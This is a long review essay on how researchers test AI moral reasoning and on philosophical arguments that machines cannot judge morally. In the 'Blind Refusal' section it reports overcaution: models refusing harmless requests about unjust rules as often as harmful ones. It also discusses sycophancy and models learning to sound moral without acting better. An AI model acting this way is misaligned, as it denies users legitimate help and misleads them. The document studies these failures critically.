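Snoswell and colleagues also suggest judging a model by whether it is *reasonable* rather than whether it matches human verdicts, since reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions. The model's verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should have adequate reasons for them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. By this standard, a model could choose either A or B and still pass. But somebody has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and people will disagree about that too. Some would consider it unreasonable to count a patient's drinking at all.

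### Reasoning step by step

Moral reasoning can be split into four steps: noticing the relevant features of a case, turning them into reasons, weighing the reasons, and reaching a conclusion. A model might be good at some of these steps and bad at others, and a score based only on its verdicts wouldn't show which. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested each step separately, as well as whether models could identify what further information would help.

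The first experiment used 12 vignettes from earlier research. Six models and members of the public answered questions about each one, listing the relevant features, giving them weights, explaining why they mattered and drawing a conclusion. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one at each step. The second experiment used 12 new vignettes. The researchers removed morally loaded words from these and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers.

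| Step | Published vignettes: models compared with the public | New vignettes with irrelevant details: models compared with the public |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing relevant features | Four of six better | Three worse |
| Turning features into reasons | One better | No clear difference |
| Weighing | Three better | Two worse |
| Concluding | One better | No clear difference |
| Spotting missing information | Four better | One better |

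No model did significantly worse than the public at any step in the first experiment. In the second, the models lost their advantage in noticing and weighing, and some did worse than the public. Kilov and colleagues conclude that tidy vignettes make models look more competent than they are.

The differences were moderate. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people preferred GPT-4o's list of features to the public's about 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment, the best result of any model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the worst result in the second, at about 41 per cent. The comparison somewhat favoured the human answers, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each vignette but used each model's first answer.

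The philosophers did no better than the public at any step. They may have no special skill at judging everyday cases, or the people comparing the answers may have been unable to recognize it. If the second explanation is right, the comparisons may also have missed differences between the models and the public. The steps also depended on one another, because a person or model that missed a feature could not then weigh it. Each experiment used 12 vignettes and the models are now old, so the study is more useful for its method than for its ranking of models.

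*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate AI moral reasoning, argues that most tests examine whether models share human moral priorities and neglect whether they can work out what those priorities require in practice. For example, two hospitals may both want to allocate kidneys fairly, but one may think fairness requires a waiting list while the other thinks it requires giving priority to the sickest patients. A model that mentions fairness in such a case has still not done the harder task of working out what fairness requires.

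### The philosophers' rubrics

*MoReBench* (2025), a collection of 1,000 dilemmas by Chiu and colleagues, is probably the most ambitious attempt to score moral reasoning without scoring the verdict. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a kindness. In others an AI system has to act. For example, a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

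For each dilemma, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote a rubric, a weighted list of at least 20 items that a good analysis should cover or avoid, and a second expert reviewed it. The weights range from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful. For example, a rubric for the kidney case might give 3 for considering B's dependants, 2 for considering life expectancy and −3 for suggesting a bribe. An answer that discussed the dependants but omitted life expectancy would earn 3 points for the dependants and 3 for not suggesting a bribe, which is 6 of the 8 available points, or 75 per cent.

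Chiu and colleagues tested whether the rubrics favoured particular verdicts. Experts wrote high-quality analyses of 30 dilemmas, and other experts wrote equally careful analyses arguing for the opposite conclusions. The two sets scored almost the same. This is an advantage over tests that compare a model's verdicts with the majority's, because a model can take the less popular side and still get full marks.

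The main results concern *thinking traces*, the text that reasoning models produce before their final answers. The traces avoided harmful recommendations about four-fifths of the time, but on average they met fewer than half of the criteria for weighing considerations against one another. In one dilemma, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to connect students' reliance on AI chess tutors with the risk that they would be worse at thinking for themselves in a tournament. In their traces, Claude models tended to discuss the considerations in a detached way and recommend a compromise without saying what anyone should do. Scores on *MoReBench* were almost unrelated to scores on tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge.

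Part of the weakness may be due to how much of the models' thinking the researchers could see. Companies such as OpenAI usually release only summaries of that thinking, which can leave out considerations that the model took into account.

### A more favourable reading

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. The models' written analyses covered roughly 60 to 75 per cent of the rubric by weight, but the philosophers had to list everything relevant, whereas the models had to analyse a dilemma. A good essay selects a few considerations and connects them, so it will leave out many items that belong on a complete list. The benchmark also lacked a good human score for comparison. Chiu and colleagues scored some analyses by experts, but only to check the rubrics, and those scores are hard to match to the models'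 percentages.

Zhu and Lazar therefore had seven models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had done. An automated judge then decided how many of the philosophers' points each model's rubric captured.

| Model | Human points captured by the model's rubric | Score for the model's written analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
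| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The three leading models captured 83.6 to 89.0 per cent. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that models can identify the relevant facts and turn them into moral considerations about as well as the experts.

They also counted points that appeared only in the models' rubrics or only in the philosophers'. This comparison covered 11 models and used 100 dilemmas on which the philosophers had unusually many unique points. Even on these dilemmas, the models' rubrics contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers'. However, about 45 per cent of the models' unique points concerned practical wisdom or the framing of the problem, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or distinguishing facts from assumptions.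 Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some readers may not count these as moral considerations.

In one dilemma that shows the difference, a music journalist must decide whether to write an anniversary piece about a much-loved band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosopher's rubric included the points that another journalist might write the piece anyway and that refusing would punish band members who had done nothing wrong. GPT-5.4's rubric included other points: the investigation was still going on, the journalist was a lifelong fan and might be biased, and consulting an editor would be sensible. The point about bias is good, but advice to consult an editor would suit nearly any dilemma in journalism, whereas the philosopher's points require some thought about this one.

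Finally, Zhu and Lazar argue that many of the human criteria were badly written. Experts writing criteria for *MoReBench* were told to include only points that most good answers would make. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark against this instruction and proposed changes, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. They rewrote 44 per cent of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

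### Does the rubric task measure reasoning?

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 with eight billion parameters, captured 86.2 per cent of the human points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 2.8 percentage points less than Claude Opus 4.6. If capturing these points demonstrates expert-level moral analysis, Llama 3.1 8B has reached that level too, even though its written analyses scored about 15 points below those of the leading models.

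Zhu and Lazar accept something close to this, suggesting that small models learn the relevant moral concepts from their training text and that later training determines how well a model organizes them in an answer. This is possible, since common moral ideas appear throughout written English. Alternatively, the task may be too easy, because a long list that mentions harm, honesty, the people affected, alternatives and uncertainty will overlap with most rubrics for most dilemmas. Scoring each model's rubric against the philosopher's rubric for a different dilemma would test this. If the mismatched rubrics also captured 70 per cent, a score of 86 would be much less impressive.

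The rewriting has a similar problem. One original criterion, for a dilemma about refusing medication, required the answer to explain that refusal "leaves your therapist with an unclear path forward". The new version requires the answer to address the practical implications of declining medication. The original was arguably too narrow, since a good adviser might well have left that point out. But the new version is much easier to satisfy, so scores would have risen whether or not the old criterion was faulty. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, rose from 69.7 to 89.0 per cent, and GPT-5.4 rose from 70.2 to 89.9. The two models were almost level both times, which suggests that neither version of the rubrics distinguishes them very well.

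Both studies also used a model, OpenAI's open GPT-oss-120b, to do the marking. Chiu and colleagues compared its decisions with experts' marking, using a measure that penalizes both missed points and undeserved credit, and it scored about 76 out of 100 in the group of answers where it did worst. That is good enough for rough comparisons, but a judge that is slightly too generous about whether two points "express the same idea" could add a lot to a capture rate. Zhu and Lazar had three different models check which criteria were too narrow, and all three found more fault with the human criteria than with the model-written ones. But all three may be biased toward criteria written the way models write them. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), which Lazar also co-wrote, compares using models to judge one another's moral sensitivity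 to "having the students mark each other's homework".

Zhu and Lazar are right that 60 to 75 per cent was not a failing score, and their study weakens the case that models reason badly. It gives much weaker support to the claim that models match experts. Both studies mostly measure which considerations a text mentions, and a skilful imitation of moral reasoning would mention the same ones. Zhu and Lazar concede that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right reasons.

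### Distractions and pressure

A better way to find out what a model responds to is to change the case and see whether the answer changes. The simplest changes are to the wording and order of options, which affected verdicts in several of the studies described earlier. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers.

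Emotional material is a harder test because emotion is sometimes relevant. A patient's despair may matter to a decision about that patient, but a sad story about a stranger should not. Andrew Shaw and colleagues (2026) tested models with positive, negative and neutral short stories unrelated to the dilemma. Zhu and Lazar report that the emotional stories shifted the models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even where the right answer was fairly clear.

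Kilov, Guyot and colleagues used the same stories and got a more encouraging result. They had GPT-5.4 write thousands of vignettes about topics such as harm, fairness and loyalty, in settings from family life to public institutions, and kept 1,000. They then asked eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the morally relevant features of each vignette. The models did this once with the vignette alone and again with an unrelated story, irrelevant details or someone else's chat history added as noise.

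To compare the lists without a human or AI judge, the researchers used a program that converts text into a series of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The score for a pair of lists measures how closely their two series point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. Lists from unrelated vignettes scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, so a score in that range would suggest that the noise had changed the subject entirely. Lists from the same vignette with and without noise averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. A model with only half a billion parameters scored about as low as unrelated vignettes in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least severe failures.

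Noise often changed how many features the models listed. Kilov and colleagues interpret this as a change in format, where a model splits one consideration into two or merges two into one, but they admit that their measure may be too coarse to detect a real moral change. They also point out that stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity. For example, a model that answered every question with "harm, fairness and consent" would be perfectly stable.

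Their result doesn't contradict Shaw's, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose a model reads a sad story about an orphan and then the kidney case. It may still list age, drinking and dependants as the relevant features, but give the dependants more weight and switch its choice from A to B. A test of verdicts would detect the switch, but Kilov and colleagues' measure would not. Models may therefore have become good at noticing what matters in a noisy text while remaining easy to sway when they weigh it. The two studies can't establish this, because that would require recording the features, weights and verdicts of the same models on the same cases.

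Most of the evidence for noticing also comes from text. *EgoNormia* (2025), by Rezaei and colleagues, tested models on social norms in first-person video and found that they did far worse than humans. Lazar objects that many of its multiple-choice questions were ambiguous, and has helped label 190 video clips for a test that asks models to produce their own analysis. Lazar draws no firm conclusion yet about how well models reason from video.

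A user can also push a model towards an answer by insisting. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*, and Lazar treats it as another failure of robustness. It is harder to test for than distraction because a competent adviser should sometimes give way. If the doctor replies that A has missed every appointment for a year, the model has a new reason to reconsider. If the doctor only repeats that B is the obvious choice, the model has no new reason, unless it takes the doctor's confidence as a sign of knowledge that the vignette left out. A good test would therefore compare how often a model changes its answer after a relevant reason with how often it does so after mere insistence, because a low overall rate of change could just mean that the model ignores good reasons too.

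### Coherence across cases

A model can give a defensible answer to every case and still apply no consistent principle. It might favour a younger patient one day because younger patients have more to gain, and an older patient the next because every life counts equally. Both reasons are respectable, but the person getting the advice can't predict which principle the model will apply next.

Lazar considers coherence the main unsolved problem in AI moral reasoning, and describes an experiment he ran on it with Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement that differed only in how much of some good or bad thing they described. The models put the versions in the expected order with about 97 per cent accuracy. The researchers then had the models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, repeating every comparison 20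 times and reversing the order of the two statements in half of the repetitions.

Suppose a model must choose between restoring someone's sight and a transplant that gives a patient one, two, five or more extra years of life. A coherent model may prefer either. But if it chooses the two-year transplant over restoring sight 40 per cent of the time, it should choose the five-year transplant at least as often. If it chooses the five-year transplant only 30 per cent of the time, its preferences are incoherent, even though it ranks five extra years above two.

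The best models kept to the expected pattern 70 to 80 per cent of the time. GLM 4.5 Base, a model trained only to predict text, did so 10 per cent of the time, so training after the text-prediction stage evidently makes a large difference. Chance may explain some of the remaining failures, because a win rate based on 20 choices can easily vary by several points. Models were also more coherent on subjects close to those covered in their alignment training, which is meant to make them behave well. Lazar suspects that this training gives a model a consistent character that weakens on unfamiliar subjects, but has not yet tested this.

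*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes measuring moral competence by structural conditions such as coherence before deciding which values a model should have. This avoids having to choose a human answer key. The order also makes sense, since there is little point in arguing over the values of a system that doesn't apply any consistently. But coherence alone is easy to achieve. The one-line program from earlier, "choose the younger patient", is coherent, yet it would pick a dying 30-year-old over a healthy 31-year-old.

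### Rules that deserve no obedience

Applying a rule well includes recognizing when it should not apply. Suppose a hospital requires transplant patients to confirm their address in person every month, and removes a woman from its list because she missed a visit while in intensive care at the same hospital. Most people would help her get around the rule, or at least fight it.

In the 2026 paper *Blind Refusal*, Cameron Pattison, Lorenzo Manuali and Lazar tested whether models would help in such cases. Lazar explains that they started with real requests from online forums and built cases in which a rule was unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to do so, and helping the user would harm nobody. They added control cases where a refusal would be justified. A model with good judgement should help in the first group and refuse in the control cases.

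OpenAI's GPT models refused harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same high rate. Grok, from xAI, was willing to help with many requests of both kinds. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better, though every model showed some tendency to defend rules that did not deserve it. Lazar blames the way developers train models to follow rules, which seems to lead the models to enforce rules on users too.

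A cautious model might reasonably refuse more often than a friend would, because it has only the user's account, and people who want to evade a good rule also call it absurd. But caution doesn't explain why the GPT models refused both groups at about the same rate, since a cautious judge would still refuse the harmful requests more often. A refusal also doesn't show that the model failed to recognize the injustice. It may have recognized that the rule was absurd and refused because its training rewarded refusal, which is how Lazar interprets the results.

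### From judging to acting

Lazar's distinction between knowing which action the reasons support and being disposed to take it therefore matters for any system that does more than give advice. Snoswell and colleagues think that models' understanding of morality far exceeds their moral behaviour. They see an opportunity in this, because recognizing good reasoning is easier than producing it. A model that can recognize it could score the attempts of a model in training, and reinforcement learning could then use the scores to improve behaviour. But the facsimile problem applies here too, because if the scoring model rewards text that sounds like good moral reasoning, the model in training may learn to sound better and act as before.

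Lazar is optimistic that better judgement can lead to better conduct, and thinks AI agents will need that judgement. An agent that can operate many kinds of software will face far more situations than a developer can write rules for, so it will have to recognize for itself which considerations apply. But Lazar calls this line of research a bet that could turn out wrong. People who want to behave better don't usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the most direct route, and some people behave well with little talent for ethical argument.

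As evidence, Lazar points to the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He suspects that people could trust it with such varied work because the underlying models reasoned well about how to act responsibly. But better programming ability could also explain much of that success. In their study of noisy vignettes, Kilov and colleagues warn that good performance on written cases doesn't show that a model would act well in practice, although they expect the ability to help once developers use reinforcement learning to draw on it.

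An agent could also behave well on the tasks its developer tested but unpredictably on new ones, if Lazar is right that a model's trained character weakens on unfamiliar subjects. The ladder experiment can't show whether this happens, because it recorded only stated preferences, and Lazar doesn't assume these match what a model would choose in a real situation.

A hospital that wants a model to manage its transplant list would need to watch the model run a realistic simulation of the list over many weeks, with incomplete files, impatient doctors and the occasional bad rule. Good answers to questions about kidneys would not be enough. Few researchers have tried this kind of test. Only two of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed placed models in interactive scenarios where the models' choices affected what happened next.

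## Arguments that no machine can make moral judgements

Some philosophers argue that no machine can make a moral judgement, and would say so even of a model that ran a simulated transplant list for months without making a bad decision. Most of their arguments concern what a judgement is, so higher test scores wouldn't refute them.

Two imaginary advisers, an experienced doctor and a machine, help separate the arguments. Both answer a transplant ward's questions by text message, and their answers are identical in every case, including cases nobody has thought of yet. They recommend giving a kidney to Patient A, explain that A has more years of life to gain, and switch to Patient B if a scan shows that A has a fatal cancer. The doctor feels for the patient who loses out, while the machine feels nothing.

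### From "is" to "ought"

Philosophers usually trace the gap between "is" and "ought" to David Hume. Applied to systems that learn from people's verdicts, the argument runs as follows:

1. The training data record what people judge, for example that most respondents would choose A.
2. Facts about what people judge do not, by themselves, imply that anyone ought to choose A.
3. A system trained on these data has nothing else to go on.
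4. So the system has no grounds for its verdicts about what ought to be done, even when they happen to be right.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, defend a version of this argument. They take the second premise from the philosopher Daniel Singer, who states it modestly, as the claim that no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users and soon repeated their racist and misogynistic remarks, even though the fact that people talk this way doesn't imply that anyone should.

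Choosing better people to learn from may not help much. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people favoured their own group without noticing, or overlooked misconduct when doing so benefited them. In the research they cite, irrelevant factors also swayed professional ethicists' intuitions as much as anyone else's. Someone therefore has to decide which judgements are fit to learn from. If the system decides this using principles it learned from the same judgements, the reasoning is circular. A developer could close the logical gap by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values, whatever they are, but would then have to justify that premise.

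The argument came up in the dispute over Delphi. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the first Delphi paper, argues that even a perfectly representative bank of judgements would be useful only for describing morality, and that Delphi's makers had slipped into prescribing it. For instance, they had highlighted outputs that three of them considered approximately correct. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the makers reply that Delphi is built on claims like "people think abandoning babies is bad", not on the claim that abandoning babies is bad. The distinction is real, but Delphi's answers left out the words "people think", so anyone who read "it's wrong" would naturally take it as a verdict.

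The third premise is the weak point in the argument. Singer's principle is about valid arguments, and training a model is not an argument. Nobody deduces "A ought to get the kidney" from the survey. Training changes the system, which then produces verdicts that may be good or bad. The doctor learned in a similar way. Parents and teachers told the doctor that hitting and lying were wrong long before the doctor could say why. Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, points out that human values also come at least partly from outside the person. If learning from other people's judgements left someone with no grounds for their own, the doctor would have none either.

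People can also use what they have learned to criticise the people who taught them, and a trained system may be able to do the same. A language model's training text includes the case against slavery as well as the case for it. A model that has learned both that every patient's suffering matters and that homeless patients should come last could use the first idea to reject the second. It might not do so, and its criticisms might be poor, but a system that starts from people's judgements doesn't have to keep them all. Kim and colleagues concede that learning from examples doesn't automatically involve the fallacy, particularly if ethical principles are used to validate what the system learns.

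Their own solution keeps facts and principles apart. People write ethical principles in formal logic, the principles generate a factual test for each planned action, and machine learning only estimates whether the action passes. For example, a principle about doing the most good might require that patient A would gain at least as many years from the kidney as patient B, which hospital records can help check. People still have to choose the principles, though, and they also learned their ethics from others.

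Even if the argument were sound, a system could still reproduce people's verdicts and how those verdicts are distributed, since both are facts about people. The argument would show that a system can't respond to the same reasons people do, and so can't be a full moral agent, but only if the system's sole basis for choosing A is that people choose A. The machine adviser must have some other basis, because it abandons A when the scan comes back.

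### Rules that nobody can write down

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, object to weapons that would choose their own targets. One of their objections is that moral judgement is *uncodifiable*, meaning that nobody can reduce it to a complete list of principles. The philosopher John Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), sets the argument out in three steps:

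1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

The best-known defence of the second premise is John McDowell's 1979 paper "Virtue and Reason". McDowell thought that however subtle a moral code was, cases would keep turning up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy went further, arguing that human moral judgement responds to the particulars of each case and doesn't depend on general principles at all. Purves and colleagues find support even among philosophers who favour principles, such as the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, who accepted that any rule of conduct would need exceptions.

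It's easy to think of cases where a programmed moral rule gives bad results. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, consider an AI adviser with a built-in rule against all violence, which would be unhelpful to someone who could tackle an armed attacker in the street. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines a programmer who tries to prevent suffering with a rule against making people cry. The rule forbids vaccinating children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but will need another for the next case, and the program is still following a rule about crying rather than suffering.

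Kim and colleagues reject this premise and maintain that moral reasoning is fundamentally rule-based. Someone who can see that it is wrong for Jane to lie gratuitously to Mary can also see that it is wrong for Mary to lie gratuitously to Jane, which suggests that they are applying the same rule to both. But applying that rule requires deciding which lies are gratuitous, and this takes the kind of judgement that McDowell had in mind.

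The first premise is easier to dispute. Purves and colleagues support it by citing Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, who argued that a computer needs a discrete list of instructions and that no such list could capture the tacit, intuitive knowledge people use to make decisions. Danaher replies that programmers don't have to write the moral principles themselves, because they can have a machine infer its own from many cases, or perhaps one day copy the workings of a human brain.

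A language model follows rules in the sense that every step of its arithmetic is fixed. But these are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and none of them is a rule to prefer the patient with longer to live. Similarly, the cells in the doctor's brain obey the laws of chemistry, but the doctor doesn't choose a patient by applying those laws. McDowell's point was about codes that a person could write down and apply mechanically. A model's few billion numbers are not a code of that sort, because nobody can read them as moral advice.

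A stronger premise, that no finite set of instructions of any kind could produce good moral verdicts, would rule out the doctor as well as the machine, unless human judgement depends on something outside the physical brain. The doctor's brain is also finite, and if the laws of chemistry determine what it does, then a complete description of the brain and those laws would yield the doctor's verdicts.

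Véliz's worry about stand-ins still applies to learned systems, such as the model that approved of freeing "rightfully convicted" prisoners. It also applies to people who judge life expectancy by age. Tests can show how often a given system relies on stand-ins and whether it stops when one fails, but the results wouldn't support a claim about all machines. Purves and colleagues, by contrast, say their claims "hold in every possible world where there are minds and morality".

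This argument has the widest reach of any in this section. If it's sound, the machine adviser could not exist, because a case would eventually arise that its rules didn't cover, and its answer would differ from the doctor's. The argument would rule out all five senses of emulation, including matching people's verdicts over an unlimited range of cases. A system could still match their verdicts in most ordinary cases.

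### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues have another objection, which would apply even to a machine that always decided as well as a person:

1. Whoever makes a life-or-death decision must make it for the right moral reasons, as well as getting it right.
2. Machines cannot act for reasons.
3. So there is something wrong with letting a machine make a life-or-death decision, however good its decisions are.

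Purves and colleagues support the first premise with stories about soldiers. One soldier joins a just war because he hates an ethnic group and wants to kill its members, but he obeys every law of war and kills only legitimate targets. Another is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral considerations. Most people would be uneasy about sending either to fight, although neither does anything that a decent soldier in the same position would not do. Purves and colleagues think a machine that kills is like the sociopath, and that deploying many such machines would be like having a policy of recruiting sociopaths.

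Purves and colleagues regard the objection as a strong reason against using such weapons, but one that other reasons could outweigh, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept that it has an odd consequence. The objection would apply to a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians, since it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, but not to an ordinary landmine that kills whoever steps on it. They still think the more discriminating landmine would be better in other respects.

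Critics point out that real soldiers often lack the right reasons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is preferable to a soldier who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. In *Philosophical Disquisitions*, Danaher imagines a soldier of sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine that has no moral reasons but does so only 5 per cent of the time. It would be hard to explain to the soldier's extra victims why the soldier's reasons mattered more than their lives.

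These replies concern whether to use the machine. Whether it can have reasons is a separate question, which depends on what having a reason involves. Purves and colleagues consider two accounts. On the first, a person takes something as a reason by having a belief-like attitude that it counts in favour of an act. On the second, a person takes something as a reason when it strikes them as salient, so that they find themselves thinking about it. Purves and colleagues say that AI can manifest neither attitude.

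Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disagrees that moral agency requires consciousness. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take a passport to Zurich because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. On a popular view, desires are also defined by what they do, which is to combine with beliefs to produce actions. If a machine has states that work in these ways, it can believe that helping a stranger is right, want to do what is right, and help for that reason.

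Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. In the kidney case, an adviser has to notice the result of A's scan, treat it as counting against giving A the kidney, and change the recommendation because of it. The machine adviser does everything that would normally show that a person has these abilities. Purves and colleagues could insist that it only behaves as if the scan counted against A, but they would then need to say what more the doctor does. They could answer that the doctor really cares, but that would turn this argument into one about feeling.

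Researchers have rarely tested whether a real language model's stated reasons play any part in its verdicts. If they played none, the model would not have the doctor's reason on any of these accounts.

The first premise is also doubtful for decisions like the kidney case. If the doctor picked the right patient only to please a colleague, we would think less of the doctor, but the kidney would still have gone to the right patient. The doctor's motives seem to matter more to whether he or she deserves praise than to whether the decision was acceptable. Purves and colleagues hold the stronger view that acting rightly requires the right intention. That view has a long history in thinking about war, and philosophers still disagree about it.

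If the argument succeeded, it would count against machines having full moral agency. A machine could still match people's verdicts and how those verdicts vary from person to person. It could also count as responsive to the same reasons in the sense used so far. It would fail only on a stricter sense of responsiveness, which requires the machine to grasp those considerations *as* reasons.

### Moral zombies

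In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves just like one but has no experiences. It cries at sad films and feels no sadness. Véliz asks whether a zombie could be a moral agent, and concludes that it could not, for reasons that also apply to algorithms:

1. A moral agent must be able to govern itself by moral reasons and to answer for what it does.
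2. Only a being that values things can do this, since a moral reason is something that matters to the agent.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

The argument depends most on its third premise. According to Véliz, feeling works like an internal laboratory. When people think about hurting someone, they remember what pain is like and flinch, and this helps to guide what they do. An AI system without feelings could have a list of "values" with a number attached to each, but the items would not matter to it. If it carried someone's shopping, it would not do so because the person's arms ached, since it would have no idea what aching arms feel like. A moral agent does not need to have experienced every kind of pain, as people who have never given birth can want to relieve the pain of labour, but it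 must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like.

Véliz follows Hume in holding that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally. This fits the common idea that moral judgement is, as AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes it, the point where thought becomes practical. Someone who sincerely judges that they ought to visit a sick friend usually feels some pull to go. Véliz also cites psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and able to discuss moral arguments but show no remorse, so intelligence evidently isn't enough to produce moral concern.

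Some of the supporting claims are out of date. Véliz wrote in 2021 that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only reprogram it. A user can now give a language model a new fact about A, and it may change its recommendation without being reprogrammed. This doesn't show that the fact matters to the model, but it means the difference between the doctor and a machine has to lie in feeling itself, not in an inability to respond to arguments.

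Semler imagines being asked to help build a robot that is a moral agent but has no consciousness, and argues that it would lack nothing essential to moral agency. The robot could act on beliefs and desires. It could have a concept of pain, since we think about other people's pain without feeling it. It could also understand why an act is wrong, if understanding means being able to follow an explanation, give one in your own words and apply it to a similar case. And a desire for other people's wellbeing could motivate it. Most philosophers reject the idea that people act only for the sake of their own feelings.

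Semler argues that moral understanding doesn't come from experience, using cases where we understand a harm that we can't imagine from the inside. We know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we have no idea what its suffering is like. We can't learn what depression is like from ordinary sadness, and a depressed friend might reasonably object if we said we could.

But everyone in these examples has felt something, so Véliz could reply that we recognize the octopus's suffering as bad because we know suffering from our own case, even if the octopus's is very different. Semler accepts that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness, that the claim is partly speculative, and that the argument mainly shifts the burden of proof. That seems fair. If the machine adviser knows that pain is bad, why people avoid it and how much of it each patient faces, a defender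 of Véliz's view has to explain what knowing how pain feels would add to its judgement. But Semler hasn't shown that the adviser's knowledge could have come from a world in which nobody felt anything.

If feeling is necessary, the machine adviser is not a full moral agent. It also uses a different process from the doctor, whose flinch is part of reaching a verdict. It could still give the same verdicts, with the same spread, and change them in response to the same facts. Véliz doubts that a real algorithm would ever match people this closely, but that doubt rests on the earlier argument about rules and stand-ins.

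### How much feeling sentimentalism requires

Sentimentalism is the view that moral judgements consist of emotions or depend on them. In its simplest form, judging that an act is wrong is feeling a certain kind of disapproval. The machine adviser would then make no moral judgements, even though its messages matched the doctor's word for word, because its "A should get the kidney" would not express approval as the doctor's would.

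The simple form of sentimentalism also has trouble with a doctor who, after twelve hours on duty, judges that it would be wrong to let a rich patient jump the queue but feels only tired. Sentimentalists can avoid this problem by saying that to call an act wrong is to say that guilt or anger would be a fitting response to it. But then it's less obvious that whoever makes the judgement has to feel anything, since one can apparently work out that an emotion is fitting without having it.

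Raffaele Rodogno, whose view Semler discusses, thinks that a judge needs emotions to master the concept of wrongness. He compares a being without emotions to a blind person with a device that identifies the light reflected by any object. This person could say which things are red, but would not fully grasp why some colours seem calming and others don't. Semler replies that the blind person can learn which colours calm people, and even how this happens in the brain. He thinks it would be strange to say that someone who knew all this had no concept of red.

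Both seem partly right. The blind person has the concept but lacks some knowledge that sighted people have. For a sentimentalist, the question is whether the missing knowledge is minor or central. If morality concerns what people have reason to resent or feel guilty about, then a judge who has never resented anything relies entirely on other people's reports. The reports the machine adviser relies on are good enough for it to agree with the doctor every time. A sentimentalist who still denies that the machine is making judgements has to explain why the feelings behind a judgement must be the judge's own.

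Another tradition regards feeling as an obstacle to moral judgement. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu for an artificial moral adviser based on the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. By that standard, a machine's lack of sympathy is not a defect. Kantians also hold that moral demands don't depend on anyone's feelings. Whether the machine makes moral judgements therefore depends partly on an old dispute about the nature of morality, which experiments on language models are unlikely to settle.

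### A life of one's own

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that making moral judgements requires a life as well as a mind. It starts with a story about Adam, whose father is in a coma. With aggressive treatment his father would probably live another ten years in worse health, and without it he would probably die and his organs could save three people. Adam can't decide. A friend recommends an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that predicts with great accuracy what a panel of experts would advise. Adam does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

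Most readers will feel that Adam has done something badly wrong, whatever the app said. Nobody would feel this about someone who used an app to calculate mortgage payments or trusted a mechanic about a strange engine noise. Sparrow explains the difference by saying that anyone competent could solve the mortgage problem for you, whereas a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. If Adam later regrets his decision, the remorse will be his, even if the advice was good.

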